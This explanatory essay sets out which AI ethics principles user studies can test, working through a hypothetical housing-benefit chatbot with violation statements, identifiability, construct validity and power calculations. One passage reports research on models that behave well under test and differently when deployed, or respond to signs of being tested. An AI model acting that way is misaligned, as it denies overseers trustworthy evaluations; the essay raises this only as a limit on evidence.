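# Which AI principles a user study can test, and what evidence the others need

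## The shared principles and what counts as a user study

Principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are general standards for how people should build and use it, such as treating people fairly or keeping their personal information private. Governments, companies, professional bodies and charities have published hundreds of documents setting out such principles, most of them since 2016. Anyone who endorses a principle eventually has to show that a particular system meets it, and one obvious way is to have people try the system and record what happens. This method can test some claims but not others, depending on what the principle requires and what kind of evidence people can supply.

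### The eleven principles

A lot of later research uses a list from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They searched for AI guidelines from any kind of organisation, found 84, and coded the ethical terms in each, which fell into eleven groups. Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had its own document in the collection.

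| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | People can find out that AI is in use, how it works and why it gave a result |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | No unwanted bias or discrimination; fair access; a way to challenge decisions |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Safety, security and the avoidance of harm, including unintended harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | Someone identifiable answers for what the system does |
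| Privacy | 47 | Protection of personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | Benefit to people or to society, such as greater well-being |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | People choose for themselves, with consent and without manipulation |
| Trust | 28 | Systems and makers that deserve trust, or users who feel it |
| Sustainability | 14 | Low energy use and care for the environment |
| Dignity | 13 | Respect for human worth and human rights |
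| Solidarity | 6 | Social cohesion, shared benefits and a safety net for workers |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, and the five most common each appear in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues describe as an emerging convergence. But these counts only measure mentions, and the same review found that guideline writers disagree about what each principle means, why it matters, whom and what it covers, and how to carry it out. Under transparency, some want the source code published and others want a statement of the system's limitations. Guideline writers rarely define responsibility, and they differ on whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry should be held responsible. Several documents call for more public trust in AI, while one warns against too much of it. Under non-maleficence, harm mostly means discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, and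 the first two overlap with other principles on the list.

National documents can differ even more. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review's contrast between a 2018 Chinese white paper, which allowed for AI that gathers more information than people have consented to give, and an Indian strategy paper, which aimed for a population aware enough to consent effectively. Both statements concern privacy, yet the same product could satisfy one and breach the other.

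Corrêa and colleagues read 200 documents from 37 countries and identified seventeen principles. Much of the difference from the list of eleven comes from grouping. They merge beneficence with non-maleficence and put trustworthiness with reliability and safety. They do not list solidarity separately, but they add separate entries for labour rights, children's rights, intellectual property and truthfulness. According to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), the five most frequent principles resemble those of the earlier reviews. *Ethics Testing* (2026), a proposal for systematic tests of generative AI, bases its definition of ethics on the seventeen principles.

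*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) summarises the seven principles that the European Union's expert group on AI settled on in 2019. Four of them, transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, have close counterparts among the eleven. The other three are that people should be able to step in and overrule the system, that it should work dependably and resist attack, and that it should benefit society and the environment. McCormack and Bendechache found that the criteria for evaluating a system were best developed for fairness and were mostly starting points for the other principles.

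Only about 2% of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues read contained practical tools for implementing AI principles, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still reports no convergence on how to put any principle into operation. Someone who wants to test a system for "transparency" therefore still has to decide what to test.

### What a user study is

A user study collects data from people who use an AI system or see its output, by survey, experiment or observation. Researchers can survey many people with the same questions, or interview fewer people and let them explain their answers. In an experiment, researchers vary something, such as whether the system gives reasons for its advice, and compare the results. If they assign participants to versions at random, the experiment is a randomized trial, and they can attribute a difference in results to the version rather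 than to the sort of people who chose it. In an observational study, researchers record how people use the system without changing it, for example by watching them at work or analysing logs.

User studies of any of these forms can also differ in other ways. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes quantitative from qualitative work, laboratory from field settings, experiments from observation, and samples that represent a population from samples of specialists. The choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of method. For example, researchers learn little about a tool for radiologists by testing it with undergraduates. Tests without people don't count as user studies, whether they run a model through a fixed set of questions or have a second model play the user, but they may still provide better evidence for a given principle.

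Any user study can record three kinds of things. Suppose people use an app to decide whether to see a doctor about a mole.

- Self-report measures capture what participants say: that they understood the advice, or trusted it.
- Behavioural measures capture what they do, here whether they book an appointment.
- Outcome measures capture how things turn out for them when researchers check against ground truth, meaning what is known independently of anything participants believe or report. Here a dermatologist would examine the mole and establish whether the decision to go, or to stay at home, was right.

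A good result on one of the three does not guarantee a good result on the others. A user may report perfect understanding, follow the advice exactly and still leave a melanoma untreated. Bo and colleagues give an example from explainable AI, the field that builds tools to show why a system produced its output. Engineers in the field assumed that such explanations would help people work with AI, but experiments later found that explanations can make people rely on a system too much and make worse decisions. A questionnaire about whether the explanations seemed helpful could easily have missed this.

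### Wanting, feeling and detecting

Claims that users have "tested" a system against a principle tend to confuse three questions: whether people want the system to follow the principle, whether they feel that it does, and whether a study could detect a breach. The first two have good answers, which are easily mistaken for answers to the third.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment on how much people value each of the eleven principles, with 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and chose eleven times between two AI systems, each described by four principles in plain words. Fairness, for example, included the line "It is possible to appeal AI decisions". The researchers then estimated how strongly each principle influenced the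 choices. Privacy came first, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency, while sustainability and solidarity came last. Avoiding harm mattered more in the medical setting, and fairness ranked first when the system assessed a bank loan.

These preferences were real but weak. The published estimates imply that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over one that offered solidarity if the two were otherwise identical. The model that contained only the principles scored 0.027 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. When the researchers grouped participants by their pattern of choices, the largest group (47%) showed no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members leave ethics to institutions. That may be right, but people who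 clicked without much thought would produce a similar pattern, and the study's attention check came at the start.

Rankings of this kind also shift with the method. In *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), 1,099 people in Germany rated descriptions of AI systems, and accountability ranked first. Responsibility, its nearest equivalent, ranked sixth in the four-country experiment. The two studies used different lists and wording, so the gap is weak evidence of any change in opinion.

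Participants in Carroll's experiment read descriptions and never used an AI system or saw what one produces. The descriptions were all favourable, and the researchers list the absence of ethical breaches among the study's limitations. Strictly speaking, this was a study of preferences, not a user study. It can help a designer decide what to work on first, but it doesn't test whether any product keeps data private.

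*Do Ethical AI Principles Matter to Users?* (Pasch and Cha, 2025) comes closer to real products. It uses language models to score how favourably more than 100,000 reviews of AI products on G2, a software review site, discuss each of the seven EU principles. Favourable comments on each principle were associated with higher satisfaction, more strongly among non-technical users than technical ones. This is evidence about how people feel, but it does not show that better ethics made them more satisfied, since a customer who likes a product may write favourably about everything in it, including data protection, without having checked any of it. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app-store reviews, rightly treats reviews as evidence of users' perceptions, not as facts about the companies.

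Neither study shows whether researchers would detect a breach, which they can do only if it changes something they record. For example, a lender's software might turn down women more often than equally creditworthy men. Every applicant may want fair treatment, and most may believe they got it, because none of them sees the other decisions. A survey of applicants could therefore be very positive while the breach continued.

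### What researchers have measured so far

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how researchers try to measure adherence to the principles. They searched the computing literature for any proposed measure of the eleven principles, screened 1,618 papers, kept 257 and extracted 791 measures. Some measures count towards more than one principle or more than one part of a system, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

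| What the measure concerns | Number | Share of 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven principles together | 79 | about 10% |
| *Part of the system:* the model | 453 | 57.3% |
| The output | 337 | 42.6% |
| The interaction between user and output | 201 | 25.4% |
| The data or input | 128 | 16.2% |

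The principles that guidelines mention most often are not always the ones that researchers measure most often. Non-maleficence and responsibility each appear in 60 of the 84 guidelines, yet both are among the seven principles that together account for a tenth of the measures. Labelling may explain part of this gap, since a researcher who measures a discriminatory harm will probably classify it under fairness.

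The principles also differ in what researchers examine to measure them. Nearly nine in ten fairness measures assess the model or its output, which requires no participants, and most privacy measures assess the data. By contrast, 96% of trust measures come from the interaction between user and output, as do all measures of dignity, solidarity, and freedom and autonomy. Measures based on people's perceptions make up 17.3% of the collection, and Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell what hazard or harm these indicate. They do not recommend dropping them, because a user's unease may be the first sign of a real problem.

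Most of the measures assess a single component, such as a dataset or a model, and the team found no case in which anyone had traced such a measurement to a harm that users later experienced. One well-known score, for instance, gives the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. This shows a hazard, but it doesn't measure whether anybody read those sentences or how reading them affected that person. An auditor also needs a threshold to tell whether a system has passed, but only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate.

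The collection ended in February 2024. It covers peer-reviewed work, found mainly through computing databases, and deals more with systems built for particular applications than with widely used general-purpose chatbots. A later study, or one in a psychology journal that the search did not cover, may have linked a measure to harm that people experienced.

### Why studies with people are scarce, and when they mislead

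To connect a hazard to a harm, researchers usually have to study the people who might be harmed, and they say they would like to do more of this. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Across technical, sociotechnical and governance research, respondents valued human studies more than they practised them, and they wanted field studies more than laboratory studies. Technical researchers saw less advantage in human methods over alternatives such as automated benchmarks than sociotechnical researchers did.

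Lack of time was the biggest barrier, followed by lack of money and participants. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a fully planned $300,000 experiment, while another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Interviewees also complained about randomized trials with poor controls and studies whose methods could not answer the research question. Most respondents came through a single conference, and those who agreed to an interview probably already liked human research, so enthusiasm in the wider field may well be lower.

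Bo and colleagues warn about what they call "human-washing", the superficial inclusion of human participants to create an appearance of validity. They expect more of it if conferences or funders turn human research into a formality, and they do not conclude that everyone should run user studies. They have no figures on how common human-washing is. A vendor that presents satisfied testers as proof of a fair product would be a clear case, whether it recruited 500 or 5,000.

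## Stating a violation and deciding whether a study could show it

If an unfair product would satisfy testers just as well as a fair one, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the product is fair. Researchers can check for this problem before they recruit anyone, and so can a buyer or regulator who reads their plan. They write down what would count as a violation, work out where it would happen, and ask whether it would change anything in the study's records.

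### Writing the violation statement

Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its website to advise residents on housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. A resident describes her household, income and rent. The chatbot tells her whether she probably qualifies, explains why and lists the documents she will need. Housing officers still decide every claim, but a resident whom the chatbot wrongly discourages may never apply. The city has promised that the service will be fair and wants to test this with residents.

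To test a claim such as "the chatbot is unfair", researchers need a violation statement, which says what a system would have to do, to whom and compared with what, to break a principle. One candidate is "The chatbot more often tells residents that they do not qualify for benefits when they write in broken English than when residents in the same circumstances write fluently." Without the words "in the same circumstances", the difference might only mean that one group had higher incomes. The comparison can also be with the benefit rules, a promise the city has made, or what would have happened without the chatbot.

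The researchers also have to decide how much "more often" is too much. According to Rismani and colleagues, practitioners often use a rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's success rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If the chatbot told 60% of fluent writers that they qualified, a rate of 48% for the others would satisfy this rule. That seems far too lax for advice about a legal entitlement, where two households in the same circumstances should get the same answer.

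### Are the principles too vague to violate?

One objection to this procedure is that principles such as fairness are too vague for anyone to say when a system has violated them. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which people can sincerely and rationally interpret in different ways that lead to different requirements. Nobody can deduce a requirement from a principle alone, because each step towards a specific requirement involves a new value judgement.

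The disagreement affects results. In a hypothetical study, 100 fluent writers and 100 others consult the chatbot, and the researchers know from the benefit rules who is eligible.

| | Fluent writers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 60 | 60 |
| Told that they qualify | 60 | 60 |
| Eligible but told that they do not qualify | 5 | 15 |
| Not eligible but told that they qualify | 5 | 15 |

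The chatbot wrongly tells 25% of eligible residents who write in broken English that they do not qualify, compared with about 8% of those who write fluently. It still passes two fairness measures that Rismani and colleagues list. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets the good result, and the chatbot tells 60 people in each group that they qualify. Treatment equality compares the ratio of wrong refusals to wrong approvals, which is one to one in both groups.

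"Fairness" yields at least three violation statements here, and the chatbot breaks only one. Each statement is definite enough to test, which answers the charge that nothing could count as a violation. It doesn't answer Mittelstadt's other point, that widespread support for a principle does not carry over to the requirements people derive from it. A vendor could pick whichever statement its product passes. Anyone who reports a result should therefore give the exact statement, justify choosing it, and claim only that the system did or did not break it.

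Users can help write violation statements. Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, asked 12 people how they would judge whether chatbots and similar applications met standards such as safety and fairness, and drew 68 specific criteria from the interviews. A sample of 12 that included several students cannot settle which criteria are right, but the participants had little trouble being specific. Some of their criteria stood in for things they could not observe. One criterion for safety, for example, was clear information about how the provider handles data. A violation statement based on that criterion would test what the provider discloses, not whether the system is safe.

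### Locating the violation

The next step is to ask where the violation would happen. There are five possible places, and the city's chatbot could commit a violation in each.

| Where it happens | Violation statement | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| In one session | A resident who disputes the advice gets no way to reach a housing officer, although the city's rules require one | Fairness |
| In a difference between people's sessions | The chatbot tells residents who write in broken English that they do not qualify more often than it tells fluent writers in the same circumstances | Fairness |
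| Inside the system | The chatbot tells a resident that her income decided the answer when her postcode did | Transparency |
| In the organisation's conduct | The city keeps transcripts beyond the 90 days after which it promised to delete them | Privacy |
| In society over time | Five years after the launch, a smaller share of eligible households claims the benefit than would have claimed it without the chatbot | Beneficence |

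Violations of the same principle can happen in different places. The privacy violation in the table happens in the city's offices, but the chatbot could violate privacy in a single session by demanding a medical history that the claim does not require. The location suggests who might observe the violation, and the test below then determines whether a user study could show it.

### The test

Let *V* be a system that commits the violation and *C* a system that does not. Let *D* be the design of a study: who takes part, what they do, how the researchers assign them to conditions, what they measure and for how long. Let *Y* be everything the study records, including transcripts, questionnaire answers and later outcomes. *P*(*Y* | *V*, *D*) is then the probability distribution of the records, that is, how likely each possible set of records is when people use system *V* under design *D*. The violation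 is hidden from the study if there is a compliant system *C* for which

*P*(*Y* | *V*, *D*) = *P*(*Y* | *C*, *D*) for every design *D*.

A violation is hidden if, under every possible user study design, a compliant system would produce the same records with the same probabilities as the violating system. If those probabilities would differ under some design, a study could in principle show the violation.

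The words "every design" keep researchers from giving up after one design fails. Suppose they only read the chatbot's logs and find more refusals among people who write in broken English. A biased chatbot would produce this pattern, but so would an unbiased one if those people had higher incomes, so researchers can't tell from the logs which it is. If they instead give every participant the same household to ask about, only a biased chatbot will still refuse people who write in broken English more often.

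The test comes from statistics. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, call two explanations of some data equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. In one of their examples, a straight line relates two quantities, and researchers measure both with random error. If the quantities and the errors all follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, lines with quite different slopes can produce the same distribution of measurements. More data won't help, because even knowing that distribution perfectly wouldn't determine the slope. If the quantities follow another distribution, the same kind of data can usually reveal the slope.

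Koopmans and Reiersol also warn against adopting an assumption just because it means the answer can be recovered from the data. Someone testing the chatbot might assume that residents would notice a false explanation. A questionnaire about the explanations could then test whether they are true, but only if independent evidence showed that residents do notice false ones.

### What a participant can notice

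A participant can notice the missing route to a housing officer from her own use of the chatbot, when she disputes its advice, asks for a person and gets nowhere. She may not know that the city's rules entitle her to speak to an officer, so the researchers shouldn't wait for complaints. They can have every participant dispute the advice and then ask each one whether the chatbot offered a way to reach an officer.

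A single transcript can prove this violation. Computer scientists make the same distinction for programs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a program may never send anything over the network after reading a file. One run of the program is enough to show a breach.

Other rules concern the whole set of runs. For example, a secure system may have to ensure that nothing high-clearance users do affects what low-clearance users see. A single run cannot show whether it does, because what the low-clearance users saw has to be compared with what they would have seen in a run where the high-clearance users did nothing. Clarkson and Schneider call such rules hyperproperties.

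The statement about broken English has the same structure. One transcript in which the chatbot turns a resident down doesn't show a violation, since the advice may be correct and the resident has no other transcript to compare it with. It becomes evidence only alongside a transcript from someone in the same circumstances who wrote in fluent English.

Clarkson and Schneider also ask how many runs it takes to show a breach. Two are enough for some requirements, such as the requirement that a system always look the same to users with low clearance when it starts from the same public state. Two sessions might also be enough to expose a bias if the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same words. But chatbots tend to vary their answers, and the violation statement is about how often something happens. That makes the statement closer to another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a limit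 on a system's average response time over all its runs. No finite number of slow responses strictly proves that the system breaks the limit, because enough fast ones could still bring the average down. Researchers who study frequencies can therefore show only that a violation is very probable.

### Why random assignment reveals what nobody notices

A violation is visible only in the study's data if no participant can notice it but researchers can find it by comparing participants or conditions. Random assignment makes the comparison trustworthy. For example, the researchers could give all participants the same invented household and randomly assign them to type prepared messages in either fluent or broken English. If one group is told "you do not qualify" more often than chance would explain, the wording is the cause, even if every participant was satisfied.

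Influence on people's opinions can also show up in this way. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combines an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions with interviews of 19 people who had written with an AI's suggestions. Writers often turned to the suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas, then elaborated on what the AI had proposed. They did not notice its influence and felt in full control, since they could always edit the text. Yet experiments the paper builds on have found that writing with AI can change the opinions people express and the ones they hold afterwards. Asking writers is therefore a poor way to look for this influence, though 19 interviews can't show how many writers would miss it.

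Sometimes the comparison needs people other than the users. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. A separate group of 11,091 readers judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. Writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when they used AI. They could not have learned this from their own sessions, because the effect was on how readers saw them. When the researchers told writers about the distortions, many objected to them but still preferred the AI-assisted text, so a study that recorded only which text people chose would have missed the problem.

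### What use does not reveal

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) uses the term "credence goods" for services that customers cannot judge even after using them. A buyer can inspect clothes before paying and can find out about a wine by drinking it (Dulleck and colleagues, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). But after a car repair, a customer can tell whether the repair solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). The mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair, and the customer lacks the expertise to check the diagnosis.

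Advice about benefits is similar. If the chatbot tells a resident that she does not qualify, she cannot know whether this is true, and asking again won't help. The city also saves money whenever an eligible household fails to claim, so it has an interest in the answer.

But even when no customer can detect a violation in a credence good, researchers can sometimes find it in the data. Chiu and Karni cite a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who knew less about the best routes. Those passengers couldn't recognise a detour, but the researchers could compare the journeys. Chiu and Karni also cite a finding from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. This is weaker evidence of unnecessary surgery, because doctors' families may differ from other people in health and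 habits.

The chatbot's false explanation may be such a case. The researchers could have participants ask about households with the same income but different postcodes. If the answer changes with the postcode while the chatbot still says that only income mattered, the records show that the explanation is false. But the model might rely on the postcode without this ever changing an answer, for example because it reaches the same results another way. A compliant system would then produce the same records, so the study could not detect the violation. Knowing that a violation occurs inside the system is therefore not enough to decide whether a study could show it.

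The overdue transcripts are a clearer case. Whether the city deletes them on day 90 or keeps them for ten years, every session runs the same way, and residents feel and do the same things afterwards. A questionnaire would measure only whether residents believe the city keeps its word. If the city later used the old transcripts to pursue debts, residents might receive letters, and a study that followed them long enough could record this. But that would be a further violation, with its own statement. No user study can detect the retention alone, so someone has to inspect the city's systems to find it.

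### Limits of size, time and ethics

Even when a study could show a violation in principle, it may be one that nobody is likely to run. To measure the chatbot's effect on claims after five years, for example, researchers could introduce it in randomly chosen cities and follow eligible residents there and in the other cities. This would take many cities and five years, and by then the city would probably have replaced the chatbot. The study would also miss residents who never go online, as every user study does. These residents may lose the most if the city closes its advice counters because it has a chatbot. Only records that cover all eligible households would show the full effect.

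A study can be too small to detect a rare violation. One with 500 sessions has about a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Researchers also cannot ethically tell families in need that they do not qualify for a benefit they are owed, just to see how many give up. They can use invented households, but then they learn less about what people do when their own rent is due.

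More money, more time or a better design can overcome some of these obstacles, but none of them can reveal a violation that is hidden in principle, as Koopmans and Reiersol's example of the two measured quantities shows. A regulator who receives a study that found nothing should ask which kind of limit applied. A larger study may be worth paying for if the first was too small, but if the violation was hidden in principle, it would waste money and might make the product look safer than anyone knows it to be.

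### Why a study cannot certify compliance

The chatbot has broken the city's rule if even one participant disputes the advice and the chatbot gives them no way to reach an officer. If 500 participants dispute the advice and all of them get a telephone number, the researchers know only that the violation did not occur in those sessions. The chatbot may still fail when someone writes late at night, in Somali, or about a kind of tenancy the study left out.

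*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the same argument about tests of whether language models follow the norms their developers intend. Such tests can find violations and put bounds on a model's behaviour under the tested conditions. They cannot distinguish between two models that behave identically during the test and differently outside it. The problem gets worse if a model responds to signs that it is being tested, because the test then changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. A chatbot might also do better in a study simply because its developers had tuned it on the same kind of tidy questions. The argument concerns what evidence can establish in principle, so it does not show how often deployed systems behave this way.

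Researchers can still make a clean result more informative by building the violation into one version of the chatbot and checking whether the study detects it. If the study detects this planted violation, finding no difference in the ordinary version is stronger evidence. In the broken-English case, the city could then report that any difference between the two groups was probably smaller than a stated margin, for these households and this version of the chatbot. It would have to test again after the next update, and it would need separate evidence for every other violation statement under fairness.

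## Choosing the measure, the comparison and the number of participants

Even when a study could show a violation, researchers can miss it by measuring the wrong thing, comparing the chatbot with the wrong alternative or recruiting too few people. Suppose the city wants to test whether the chatbot gives correct advice less often to residents who write in broken English than to residents in the same circumstances who write fluently.

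### What participants can and cannot report

The easiest measure is to ask residents whether the chatbot advised them well, but even experts can misjudge how a tool affects their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found this in a randomized trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They described each task and forecast how long it would take before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

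The developers logged these times themselves, so the trial does not show that all self-report is unreliable. On the many tasks that were also screen-recorded, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the logs showed 24%. Developers could report how long a task had taken but not the effect of AI, because nobody observed how long the same task would have taken without it. Similarly, a resident cannot report what the chatbot would have told her if her English had been better.

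The 19% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to the AI tools of early 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

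This trial had a different problem. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. METR (2026) believes that the true speed-up was probably larger than measured and calls the data "only very weak evidence" of its size. Random assignment can't correct for the absence of people and tasks that never entered the trial. The city could easily have the same problem, since the residents who struggle most with its website are unlikely to volunteer for a study of it.

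Surveys are much cheaper, and they tend to give larger estimates. In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported working a median of three times as fast with AI. The researchers discarded answers from only 3% of respondents as too inconsistent or implausible, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. Two of the seven had public work that the researchers could inspect, and the researchers were confident that both had overstated their gains.

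Self-report is still the right measure when the violation statement is about what people believe. If the statement is "Residents leave the conversation thinking that the chatbot has made the official decision", the researchers have to ask residents what they think.

### Does the measure capture what it is named for?

METR's survey had separate questions about speed and value because AI can greatly increase speed while adding little value. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a display of her data in an hour instead of days, but if she hardly needs the display, the value of her work barely changes. A measure has construct validity if it captures the quality it is meant to measure, and speed has little construct validity as a measure of value.

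Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea from the social sciences to the study of fair algorithms. A construct is an abstract quality, such as socioeconomic status or fairness, that researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Every inference rests on assumptions, which can fail even for something as simple as height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging many profiles would remove random errors but not this bias, so the difference between the sexes would look larger than it is.

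Another of their examples shows that people also have to measure ground truth and can get it wrong. Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, measured a claimant's monthly income over a period that began when the person submitted the claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall within one period. The system then treated £2,000 as the monthly wage and cut the benefit. If the city checked its chatbot's advice against software with the same fault, the chatbot and the software would turn away the same residents, and the researchers would record the advice as correct.

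Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) partly summarise. The table applies them to a measure the city might be tempted to use, residents' average agreement with the sentence "The chatbot treated me fairly".

| Aspect | What it asks | Applied to the fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, it asks about fairness directly |
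| Content | Does it cover what matters? | No, it leaves out how the chatbot treated everyone else |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Compare it with the error rate in each language group |
| Discriminant | What else does it pick up? | Probably whether the resident got good news |
| Predictive | Does it predict things that researchers can observe? | See whether housing officers more often correct the advice that got low ratings |
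| Hypothesis | Does it fit what is already known? | It should fall when researchers deliberately make the chatbot unfair |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers may make the chatbot friendlier instead of fairer |

Researchers often skip these checks. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of how fair people think algorithms are. Nineteen relied on a single question, and only one had even partly validated its measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

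A published questionnaire validated once may also fail with other people or another kind of system. Tolsdorf and colleagues piloted several questionnaires with 122 people in the United States. One was a twelve-question scale of AI literacy, the most cited of its kind, which earlier researchers had validated. If its questions measured a few common abilities, people's answers to them should have been correlated. But answers to 47 of the 66 possible pairs of questions were barely correlated, and the team dropped the scale. A fairness questionnaire borrowed from research on workplaces gave consistent answers but no longer separated the kinds of fairness it was designed to distinguish. One pilot doesn't prove that these scales are useless.

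The city can test the broken-English statement without questionnaires. Before the study begins, two housing officers can separately work out from the benefit rules what each invented household should receive, then settle any disagreements. The researchers then score the chatbot's answers against the officers' answers. The scorers should see only the chatbot's replies, because the residents' messages would reveal which group each resident was in.

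### Control conditions

The violation statement should determine the control condition, which is what the comparison group gets. In the language study, both groups ask the same chatbot about the same household, and only the wording of their messages differs. If the statement were that the chatbot leaves residents worse informed than the telephone line it replaced, the comparison group would have to use the telephone line. If that group got no help at all, almost any chatbot would look good by comparison.

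*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people, grouped under five principles. Four of these are construct validity, internal validity (whether the AI caused the difference), external validity (which people, tasks and systems the result applies to) and statistical conclusion validity (whether the numbers support the claim). The fifth is that other people should be able to see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it.

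According to the guidelines, the groups' experience should be identical apart from the AI, down to the screen layout. Otherwise, researchers may measure the benefit of a better website. Researchers should also check what participants actually used. In METR's first trial, developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks for which they had agreed not to, at least once by accident. They didn't use it in about a sixth of the recorded tasks where they could. The guidelines recommend comparing people mainly by the group they were assigned to, regardless of what they then did. Dropping everyone who broke the rules would bring back the differences between people that random assignment removes.

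When people refuse to work without AI, researchers can compare two systems instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. A city could compare a new version of its chatbot with the current one in the same way. That would show whether the new version was worse, but it would not reveal a bias that both versions shared equally.

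### Planted violations

In the language study, the version with the planted violation could work like the ordinary chatbot, except that when a message is in broken English, it replaces correct advice with wrong advice often enough to lower the success rate by five percentage points. The researchers randomly assign each participant to a version and a writing style, and analyse both versions in the same way.

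If the researchers miss the gap they planted, the study cannot support a claim that the ordinary chatbot complies, because a biased version has passed the same test. This holds even though the miss may be due to chance, since a study designed to catch such a gap four times in five will still miss it about one time in five.

The planted violation has to resemble the one the city is worried about, in kind and in size. A chatbot that rejected everybody who misspelled a word would be easy to catch, but catching it would not show that the study could detect a gap of five points. A vendor that wanted an impressive demonstration would have a reason to plant something that obvious. A regulator should therefore ask exactly what the researchers planted, and whether the people who scored the answers knew which version produced them.

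Researchers can also use planted violations to test a measure. If residents rate the biased version as highly as the ordinary one, the city has direct evidence that satisfaction ratings do not detect this bias. The households are invented, so no one loses a real benefit because of the planted errors. The section on harm and benefit covers the ethical limits.

### How many people it takes to find a difference

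A study's power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Its threshold is the risk the researchers accept of reporting a difference when there is none. Most researchers use 80% power and a threshold of 0.05.

Suppose the chatbot gives correct advice to 80% of fluent writers and 75% of the others. If each participant asks about one household, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

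*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 0.80 and 0.75. The value of *a* depends on the threshold and is 1.96 for 0.05, and *b* depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second is 0.3475 and the divisor is 0.0025, so the study needs about 1,090 people per group. At a threshold of 0.005, *a* rises to 2.81 and the study needs about 1,850 people per group.

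| Success rates | Per group at 0.05 | Per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 490 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 1,850 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,510 | 11,040 |

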